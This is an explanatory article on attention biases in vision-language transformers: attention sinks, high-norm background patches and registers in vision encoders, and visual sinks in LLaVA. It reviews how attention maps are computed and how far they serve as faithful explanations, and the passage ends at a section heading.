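# Attention biases toward specific tokens in multimodal transformers, and how attention maps reveal them

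## How attention maps are drawn and what counts as a bias

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, most often images and text, and handles both as sequences of vectors. Each vector represents one token, which is a piece of a word or a small square of the image. The network's central operation is attention, in which every token gathers information from the others in proportions between 0 and 1 that the network computes anew for each input. An attention map shows these proportions as a heatmap over the image, and researchers and engineers use it to see which parts of the image a model drew on for its answer. The maps require little extra computation because the model computes the proportions anyway. They also contain bright spots with no visible connection to the question, such as a patch of blank wall. An attention bias is a systematic preference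 of this kind, for tokens that get more attention than their relevance to the question explains.

### From image to answer

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Most current ones join a vision encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that many attention studies use, is a simple example. The software resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder, itself a transformer, turns each patch into a vector. The patches attend to one another over many layers, so the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear also contains information about the rest of the dog and the scene. A small network called the projector converts these vectors to the size the language model expects. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence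 with the text tokens of the instructions and the question.

The language model passes this sequence through 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, and produces the answer one token at a time. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Since the image precedes the question, image tokens cannot attend to the question, while the later text tokens can attend to both. The vision encoder doesn't receive the question, so a map of its attention to a given image looks the same whatever the question. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake that sameness for a bias.

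CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) contrasts this design with models that put image and text tokens into one transformer. Each CLIP encoder reduces its input to a single vector, and training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together. Words never attend to image patches, so CLIP has no attention weights between them. Mapping the regions that go with a word therefore requires something else, such as the gradient of the similarity score.

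### The attention formula

Within one head, the model makes three vectors from each token: a query (what the token looks for), a key (what other tokens match it on) and a value (what it passes on). The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the output that $i$ receives, are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

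Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing with $d$. In matrix form, the operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by their total across the row makes the weights in that row sum to 1.

When nothing in the input is relevant to a head, its attention weights must still sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common explanation that the surplus collects on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. In a single example from *VisiPruner* (2025), removing the visual sinks, which are image tokens that absorb attention whatever the question, freed a total weight of 0.053. Text tokens in the opening instructions that also act as sinks gained 0.051, so hardly any of the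 freed attention went to the rest of the picture.

The attention output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A map shows only the weights, but a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose an answer token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.1, so A is eight times as bright on the map. If A's value vector has a length of 0.05 and B's has a length of 2, then A adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the output, and B adds one of length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is five times as long.

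In real models, a token's attention weight can differ from its influence on the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a text-only transformer that gives large weights to the separator token between two passages. The larger the weight on that token, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words), so the two largely cancelled and the separator contributed little. In vision-language models, *Focus Matters* (2026) found the opposite for the quarter of image tokens with the least attention. Their values give them more influence on the output than their weights suggest, though they do not dominate it.

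### Choices behind a map

A single pass through LLaVA-1.5-7B yields 1,024 tables of attention weights, one for each head in each layer, and every table has a row for every token. A picture for publication shows one grid. Somebody has to decide how to get from the tables to the grid, and the decisions are these:

- the query token, meaning whose row to show: the last token of the question, one word of the answer, or several;
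- the layer;
- the head;
- the averaging, over any or all of the above;
- the rescaling of the numbers into colours, and of the coarse grid to the size of the image.

Published methods differ on nearly all of these choices. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) averages over all the output words except the end marker. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead weights each head and each text token by its estimated importance, sums the results, and reshapes the total into a square. A plain average over heads is simpler, but if two heads out of 32 attend to the object and the other 30 attend to a sink, the average will show the sink.

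Rescaling can hide a good deal. The *COOCo* recipe normalises the weights over the image tokens alone, a common step that makes faint patterns visible. It also discards the total. A picture that received 3% of the attention comes out as bright as one that received 90%, and a reader who wants to know whether the model used the image at all cannot tell from the map. Smooth enlargement adds a different problem, since it suggests detail finer than the patches. (*COOCo* avoids this by copying each cell's value to the pixels it covers.)

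### Four ways to compute the numbers

The simplest map shows raw attention, which is the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of one layer, often the last, usually averaged over heads. It leaves out the other layers. By the last layer, every token's vector is already a mixture of many tokens, so a high weight on a patch's position doesn't necessarily mean a high weight on the patch's original content.

Attention rollout tries to correct for the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the fact that each layer adds the attention output to the vector a token already has. They model this by giving half the weight to attention and half to the token itself, and then multiply the layers together:

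$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)} .$$

$A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $R$ sums the contributions of all routes from an input token to a final token. If the attention weight from the answer token to an intermediate token is 0.4 in layer 2, and the weight from that token to a patch is 0.5 in layer 1, both weights are halved and the route contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

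Abnar and Zuidema tested the idea on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention weight. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout, though it varied widely from sentence to sentence. On a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients instead, and both correlations were low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

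Rollout also has limitations. It leaves out the value vectors, and, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, it produces the same map whichever class one wants to explain. It was also designed for models without a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour early tokens under such a mask. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and reports large artefacts on the last two image patches, which it tentatively attributes to the mask. The location differs from Abnar and Zuidema's prediction, but in either case the bright spot comes at least partly from the drawing method.

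Gradient-times-attention brings the answer in. Chefer and colleagues take the score $y$ of the output they want to explain and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight, that is, how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. They multiply this by the weight, set negative products to zero, average over heads, and accumulate over the layers. For a model with all its tokens in one sequence the rule is

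$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R ,$$

where $R$ starts as the identity matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A large weight on which the answer does not depend now drops out. So does evidence against the answer, because of the zeroing. The gradient, moreover, describes a tiny nudge, and the removal of a whole patch is not tiny.

Value-weighted attention, the proposal of Kobayashi and colleagues, puts the worked example above into general form. The brightness of a cell becomes $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, the weight times the length of the value vector after the head's output transformation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, go one step further and include direction, since two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel:

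$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed value vector and $o_i$ is the output it helps to form. A negative result means that the token's contribution opposes the output. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a text-only model, the first token of the sequence gets 0.708 of the attention on average. Weighting by value length reduces this to 0.159, and the contribution weight is 0.142. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) argues that such measures skew the comparison between words and image patches unless one first subtracts the mean value vector of each modality.

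### Four kinds of preference

A model that answers a question about a dog should attend more to the dog than to the lawn, so an uneven attention map can be appropriate. A preference counts as a bias only if it recurs across inputs that give no reason for it. These biases come in several kinds.

One kind of bias is a preference for particular tokens, and attention sinks are the standard example. Su and colleagues' working criterion is that a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from the whole sequence exceeds the average by some large factor, 1,000 in one study. They also require that the token carry little information, so a token that everything attends to because it holds the answer is not a sink.

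A preference for certain positions looks similar to a preference for certain tokens on a single attention map, but the two can be distinguished by comparing many maps. Position is the likelier cause if the bright cell stays in the bottom row as the picture changes, while content is likelier if the cell follows patches of plain background wherever they appear. The two are hard to distinguish for the first token of a text, because its content and position are both nearly constant.

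A bias toward a modality is measured by the total attention its tokens receive. *Look on Demand* (2026) measured these totals in LLaVA-1.6-7B, where image tokens far outnumber text tokens, and found that the image receives more attention than the text only in the early layers. How strong such a bias appears depends on whether attention is counted per modality or per token. With 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, an even spread would give the image 92% of the attention. If the image received 60%, it would have most of the total, but each image token would average far less than an even share. There is no agreed figure for how much attention the image should receive for a given question.

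The remaining kind, dataset-driven bias, is a preference that training rewarded. If nearly every banana in the training questions is yellow, a model can answer questions about the colour of bananas from the word alone, and attending to the fruit does not improve its answers. Preferences for tokens, positions and modalities describe where the attention weight goes, so one can identify them from enough maps. Calling a bias dataset-driven is a claim about its cause, which requires evidence about the training data or a test in which the learned regularity no longer holds. The same bias can be of two kinds. For instance, a preference for the centre of the image is both positional and dataset-driven if it arose because photographers put their subjects there.

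### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about reading attention this way predate vision-language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent text models (BiLSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients. On film reviews the rank correlation was about 0.37, compared with 0.65 for a much simpler model that processed each word separately. They then searched for alternative weights. In one negative review, the original attention focused on the word "waste", and moving it to other words, including "was", left the prediction at 0.01.

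Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights of a trained model separately for each example, which detached the weights from the network that produces them. They had not shown that any trained model attends in the alternative way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation", not necessarily the only one, so the existence of another proves little.

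They proposed four tests. The first froze attention to uniform weights. On a set of news articles, this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needs attention there and the dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. The second measured how much the weights vary when the same model is retrained from different random starts. The third trained an entire adversarial model to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This was possible, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The fourth used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905 and the adversarial ones 0.700, which suggests that the original weights held information about which words matter. On one medical dataset, however,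 the two did about equally well (0.931 and 0.932).

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation should provide. Attention gives some information about which words were useful, but it is not reliable evidence of what the output depended on without a further check, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not show otherwise. Neither side tested images or transformers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, brought the matter to questions about pictures. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the inputs that change the output when altered, and their test examines one part of it, the sign. Take the token $x^*$ with the largest weight in the map, remove it, and compute the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

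$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If the map marks $x^*$ as support for the answer, removing it should lower confidence, making $\Delta C$ positive. If confidence rises instead, $x^*$ was counting against the answer, and the case is a violation. Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, raw attention violated the test in 40% of cases and attention times gradient in 6%. When only the sign of the gradient was kept, the rate was 27%. Raw attention weights are never negative, so a raw map cannot mark a token as counting against the answer.

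The test is narrow because it examines only one token per map and counts a rise in confidence of a thousandth as much as a rise of a half. Still, it measured something that people had mostly judged by eye. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed work on explaining multimodal models from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention was the most common tool and that most evaluation was not systematic.

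### Three questions for a bright cell

One way to check for bias is to keep the image, change the question, and compare the attention maps. A cell that stays bright is suspect, unless both questions are about the same object. *AnswerMap* (2026) ran a related check on Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent open model, by asking it to point at an object and checking whether the attention map was bright there. Even in the best of 36 layers, the map ranked the right cell above a random one only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because most of the attention sat on sinks and its centre hardly shifted between queries. The figure was 63% for the 8B version of the same model, so the failure is not universal.

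Value-weighted attention and contribution weights help show whether a token passes on information, but a token can be useful to the computation even if it carries no information about the input's content. The first token of LLaMA-3.1-8B contributes far less than its attention weight suggests, yet when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They argue that this vector, which points slightly against those of the other tokens, cancels the noise from many small attention weights.

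*AnswerMap* tested whether the output changes when the regions a map highlights are hidden. It divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight brightest on the map, and asked the question again. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed, for TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs) and GQA (questions about objects and their relations). It includes occlusion maps, which are made by hiding one cell at a time and recording the effect.

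| Cells greyed out | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Gradient-times-attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which gives the model one strip of the image at a time and prompts it to say whether the object is in it. The "best" attention layer is the one that scored highest on a pointing task, and a different layer might have done better on written text. Even so, raw attention did no better than chance on GQA, while the gradient version did several times better with the same model and images.

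Deletion tests can mislead when an image contains the same evidence twice. If a shop's name appears on both the sign and the window, hiding either one changes nothing, so a map that marks the sign will seem wrong. The random control also matters, because grey squares can disturb a model wherever they fall. Some attention maps clearly pass the test even with that control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested the attention of a component that picks out image regions for the model. Masking the regions the component marked reduced accuracy on V* Bench, a visual question-answering test, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%.

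## Vision encoders: background patches with outsized activations

Some bright cells in a vision-language model's attention map originate in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model does. In many encoders, a few image tokens, mostly on plain background, have vectors several times as long as the others. These are called high-norm patches, because a vector's norm is its length. They draw attention inside the encoder and, in some models, from the language model too. Researchers disagree about whether they give the language model any useful information.

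### From bright spots to long vectors

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from an odd difference between DINO and its successor DINOv2, two vision encoders that learn from images without labels. DINO's attention maps were clean enough for LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labelled examples, to work well with its features. These maps show the attention from the class token, an extra token whose final vector represents the whole image. DINOv2 is a stronger encoder for tasks such as estimating depth, but LOST did poorly with its features, and its attention maps had bright spots in the background. DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had similar spots.

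In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, the spots coincided with patches whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most vector lengths, or norms, lay between 0 and 100, but a separate group lay far above, so Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150, which selected 2.37% of the tokens. These high-norm tokens separated from the others at around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

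The high-norm patches closely resembled their four neighbours in the input image, so their content was largely redundant. Darcet and colleagues tested what the patches' final vectors contained by training linear probes, simple classifiers that receive one vector at a time. The probes correctly predicted a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% from a high-norm patch. Reconstructing the patch's pixels was also less accurate from high-norm patches. However, high-norm patches were better for identifying the subject of the whole image. A probe given one ordinary patch identified the aircraft model in 17.1% of photographs, compared with 79.1% for a high-norm patch and 87.3% for the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes (65.8% for an ordinary patch and 69.0% for a high-norm patch).

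"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content, and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about storage, but they don't show whether later layers retrieve the information, since a probe can detect information in a vector that the model never uses.

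High-norm patches were also more common near image edges, where photographs tend to show background. Part of this positional pattern came from the original DINOv2 code, which resized its position information without smoothing and produced vertical stripes of high-norm patches.

Plain content alone does not determine which patches become high-norm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, one shifted diagonally by a single patch, so that the shared patches had identical pixels. They then measured how far attention would have to move across the patch grid to turn one crop's map into the other's. For the base-size CLIP encoder, the distance was 5.4 patches for attention on high-norm patches and 2.5 for attention on the rest. The high-norm locations therefore move even when the content stays the same. Plausibly, many plain patches are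 candidates, and small changes in context or position determine which of them the encoder uses.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues added registers to give the encoder a place to store global information. Registers are extra tokens with learned starting values and no image content. The encoder processes them together with the patches and discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but most of the experiments used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

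Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the rate at which LOST correctly located an object from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs, still short of the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. Classification accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (84.3% to 84.8%). The registers also took over the information stored in high-norm patches. The aircraft could be identified from a high-norm patch 73.3% of the time in a model without registers, and from the register 71.1% of the time in a model with one.

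With OpenCLIP, registers removed the spots, but LOST's score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST was using the value vectors, which had no spots even without registers. The spots appeared only in the queries and keys, so these patches may resemble BERT's separator token, which gets a lot of attention but passes on little information.

### Which claims held up in other encoders

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to other encoders. They reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2, finding that high-norm patches sit in redundant regions, contain little local information and do better than ordinary patches at classification. Registers again cleaned the maps without reducing accuracy.

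Two of the original claims did not generalise. Bright spots in the attention map do not always coincide with high-norm patches. In DINOv2-L, the next size in the released family, a few patches dominated the attention map, but the map of output norms was much cleaner. The effect is also not confined to large models. The small DeiT-III and the base OpenCLIP both have high-norm patches, and the norms in the base OpenCLIP are even higher than those in the much larger OpenCLIP model.

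The table gives the accuracy of a probe that classifies ImageNet photographs from a single patch. Swin and PVT are hierarchical encoders, which process the image on progressively coarser grids.

| Encoder | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
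| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The advantage reverses for PVT. The position of its high-norm patches could also be predicted from them with 100% accuracy, whereas high-norm patches in DINOv2 lose local information. Even in OpenCLIP this loss is less clear than in DINOv2. A probe identified the exact position slightly more often from high-norm patches than from other patches (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error was larger.

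Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2% of norms in each encoder as high, so every encoder has "high-norm patches" by definition, even the small DINOv2, which has no separate group of them. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its analysis used the top 2.37% of patches in layer 8 of the small DINOv2 and concluded that high-norm patches mainly carry texture and background. Removing the five most active features from these patches reduced their similarity to the original representations by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. The 0.31% probably describes fairly ordinary patches. The register figure is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features had almost the same effect (47.05%).

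### The neurons responsible

Retraining an encoder with registers takes a lot of compute, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the mechanism that produces the long vectors in models that were already trained. In the base OpenCLIP model, these vectors first appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The class token's attention concentrates on them only afterwards. Across 1,000 images, fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active at the patch with the longest vector.

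To test whether such neurons cause the effect, Jiang and colleagues selected the ten neurons from the layers up to that point that were most active at high-norm patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation at all other patches to zero. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

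Jiang and colleagues showed that the outsized activations can be moved out of the image patches and into one extra token filled with zeros. With this untrained register, LOST's score using DINOv2-L rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% it reached with a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

The same technique gives causal evidence that a high-norm patch loses its local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has a misleading word written on it. In a set of about 1,000 such images, the word determined the answer 50.5% of the time. Moving the high-norm vectors onto the patches containing the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%).

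Switching the neurons off altogether lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the encoder does depend on the long vectors. Jiang and colleagues then kept the neurons off but gave each attention head one additional key and value, averaged over 1,000 images and therefore identical for every picture. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. At least for this encoder and this task, a constant could replace the supposed store of global information without reducing accuracy. In DINOv2-L, a probe can name the ImageNet class from a single high-norm patch 84.5% of the time, so these patches do contain global information, but this does not show that the encoder relies on it.

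The mismatch in DINOv2-L likely arises because Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms in the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues found that the model's highest norms drop. The attention could still be concentrated on patches whose vectors were longer one layer earlier.

### What the language model receives

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, followed high-norm patches into LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes its image tokens from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's encoder. Most norms there are below 60, and only three to five patches per image exceed 100, their threshold. Over 1,000 pairs of images and questions, each high-norm patch received on average 1.13% of the attention from the tokens of the answer, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary token, a ratio of about seven. Four such patches would still receive only about 4.5% between them. (Sinks that arise inside the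 language model received slightly more, 1.27% each.)

To find out what the patches contain, Luo and colleagues recorded the words that the language model predicted from each image token in 300 images of cats and 300 of people. They blocked attention to the image tokens so that no information could pass between them. The model tended to predict words for the main object from high-norm patches, and did this much less often from ordinary patches.

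They also trained probes on photographs, using the average of either an image's high-norm patches or five random ordinary patches. The probes identified the object's class in 86.5% of cases from the high-norm average and 51.2% from the ordinary one. They identified the scene's overall brightness in 65.3% and 36.1% of cases. The high-norm average held almost no information about the object's location, since the probes identified the quadrant containing it in only 31.0% of cases, compared with 29.5% for the ordinary average and 25% by chance.

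The next experiment gave the language model either the high-norm patches alone or all the others. GPT-4o rated 600 image-question pairs by how complex the image was and how much the question concerned the image as a whole. High-norm patches alone did well on global questions about simple images, while leaving them out helped with local questions about complex ones. With only the high-norm patches, LLaVA scored 55 on a test of object positions and 60 on counting, compared with 133 and 160 with all its image tokens.

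The advantage on global tasks is clearest in a version of LLaVA that Luo and colleagues retrained with separate projectors for high-norm patches and the rest. On the geometry problems in MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, it scored 28.9 with high-norm patches alone, 21.8 with the others and 23.4 with both. It is surprising that a few tokens beat the full set. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a geometry problem from its text, and the comparison doesn't show how often this happened because it doesn't include a run without image tokens.

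A simpler intervention requires no training. Luo and colleagues moved the high-norm patches to the front of the image sequence, where the causal mask lets all the other image tokens attend to them. MathVista scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all four of the other vision-language models they tested, but the test has 1,000 questions, so the smallest gain amounts to four answers. The average over four general benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points. Three of the four models got worse on TextVQA, which tests reading.

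Placement seems to matter. In InternVL2.5-4B, moving the patches to the front raised the MathVista score from 62.9 to 63.3, while moving them to the end lowered it to 60.2. Moving a few random patches to the front would be a useful control for gains this small.

The full method adds a component that adjusts the balance between the two kinds of token to suit the question. It improved the general average by at most 0.2 points for the 7B LLaVA and by up to 5.8 for a smaller model.

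### Evidence that the patches are dispensable

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the vectors of the patches with a norm above 75 in the last layer of CLIP's encoder, then compared the averages across images. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The closest entry to these averages in the language model's vocabulary was the fragment "igh". Fan, Tong and colleagues also report that the language model makes little use of these tokens.

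When Fan and colleagues removed the high-norm patches before they reached the language model, the average score over four groups of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. No group's score changed by more than 0.3 points. The average stayed at 52.8 when they also removed the sinks that arise inside the language model.

One study sorts all image tokens into three groups. Sink tokens, which include the high-norm patches, are nearly the same for every image. So are dead tokens, about 30% of the total, but these attract little attention. Dead tokens form late in CLIP's encoder, from around layer 21. Deleting them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, almost entirely because the model became better at locating objects from a description (54.0 to 57.7). Deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered the average to 50.1.

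The remaining 60% or so are alive tokens, whose vectors lie closer to those of words and differ from image to image. Many of them still don't lie close to the name of the object they depict. Fan and colleagues checked whether the tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's name among their nearest words. Only about 2% did when they entered the language model, and about 10% did after the seventh layer.

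### Comparing the two studies

| | Luo and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of CLIP's encoder | Second-to-last | Last |
| Norm threshold | 100 | 75 |
| Attention from the language model | About 7 times that of an ordinary token | Largely disregarded |
| Test of content | Decoded words and probes | Similarity across images |
| Test of use | High-norm patches alone, or all others | Removal |
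| Mathematical benchmark | Yes | No |

The difference in layers may matter more than the difference in thresholds. Luo and colleagues tried cutoffs from 80 to 120 in two smaller models, and scores changed by less than 0.2%. They also found weaker signs of high-norm patches in a model that uses its encoder's last layer. The two studies may therefore have selected different patches. Fan and colleagues' rough shares imply that about 10% of the image tokens, or some 58 out of 576, are sinks, compared with three to five high-norm patches in the other study. Sinks that arise inside the language model account for some of the difference.

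The results on content can be reconciled, because high-norm vectors can point in nearly the same direction across images and still carry information about each image. Suppose every such vector consists of a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, an image-specific part of length 1. If the image-specific parts of two pictures are unrelated, the cosine similarity of the whole vectors is 100/101, or 0.99, yet a probe can still learn to classify the image from the image-specific part. Subtracting the average vector before comparing images would be a better test for this information.

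Giving the model only the high-norm patches tests whether they are sufficient for an answer, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. The patches could be sufficient but not necessary if the other tokens contain the same information.

Jiang and colleagues provide evidence on both points from a related model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. The high-norm patches did leave bright spots in the language model's attention, which supports Luo and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm activations to an untrained register and did not pass that register to the language model, the spots disappeared and the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The score on MathVista, where a loss of global information should show, went from 40.9 to 41.3. This supports Fan and colleagues' view that the model does not need the high-norm patches, although the affected patches may also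 have regained local content that made up for any loss.

A decisive experiment would replace the vectors of high-norm patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of deleting them, using one set of patches chosen at the layer the model uses. One run would substitute the average high-norm vector over many images, which removes everything specific to the picture, and another would substitute high-norm vectors from a different picture. If the answers to global questions stayed the same in both runs, the language model would be using at most what these vectors share across images. If vectors from a picture of a cat made the model more likely to mention a cat when shown a dog, it would be using the image-specific part. Repeating the swap with the high-norm patches as the only image input would also show how many of the geometry answers came from the text.

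This result might apply mainly to models with CLIP-style encoders. Fan and colleagues looked for the same repeated clusters of image tokens in three more recent models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, and didn't find them in any.

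## Language models: image tokens that absorb attention whatever the question

Some bright spots that have nothing to do with the question arise inside the language model. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, mapped the attention from single words to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The map for "bird" was bright on the bird, but also on a few unrelated patches. These patches were the same for every word in the question and the answer. In one picture, they appeared for both "knife" and "cup".

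Since the patches did not depend on the word, Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the patches' own vectors. Inside this language model, a token's vector has 4,096 entries. In the unrelated patches, entries 1415 and 2533 were far larger than the others, while patches that matched the word had no such peaks. The first token of the text, the best-known attention sink in language models, had peaks at the same two entries. Kang and colleagues call these entries sink dimensions and built a detector from them:

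$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D}x_n^2}} .$$

The denominator is the root mean square of all $D$ entries, so a vector with entries of equal size would score 1. An image token counts as a visual sink if it scores at least 20. At that score, a single entry accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold from a plot of 100 questions, in which the image tokens with high attention split clearly into low-scoring and high-scoring groups.

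The sink dimensions come from the language model's training on text. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same ones as LLaMA-2-7B, the text-only model its language model derives from, and Qwen2-VL-7B has different ones (458 and 2570). In LLaVA, the large entries appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

Like high-norm patches in vision encoders, visual sinks lie mostly in the background. In Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of the sinks fell outside the main object, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens.

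### Blocking attention to the sinks

Kang and colleagues tested whether the model needs the sinks by preventing the text tokens from attending to them. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. This had little effect on performance on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a marked drop in performance.

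The researchers acknowledge that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. They also drew new random tokens in every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same. Over 32 layers, the random version therefore affects many more patches, some of which probably show the object, which may exaggerate the contrast between removing sinks and removing random tokens.

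Kang and colleagues also measured value-weighted attention. By this measure, visual sinks contributed less than the average image token despite their much larger weights.

Experiments in *VisiPruner* suggest that the model attends to such tokens because its first two layers need somewhere to put attention, rather than visual information from the image. Preventing the text from attending to any image token in these layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41. But when the text gave the image its usual total attention, all of it concentrated on one image token, the score was 61.98, and the choice of token made little difference.

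After the first layer, text tokens in the opening instructions can serve the same purpose. Blocking attention to the image in layer 1 reduced the average score across four benchmarks and two LLaVA models from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 reduced the score only to 72.1. *VisiPruner* attributes the larger drop to the value vectors in layer 1, which differ strongly between text and image tokens.

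In the middle layers (9 to 15), by contrast, masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 54.09, while masking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. Some of the brightest patches in these layers contain information needed to answer the question, so discarding all bright patches would remove that information too.

### Giving the sinks' attention to the rest of the image

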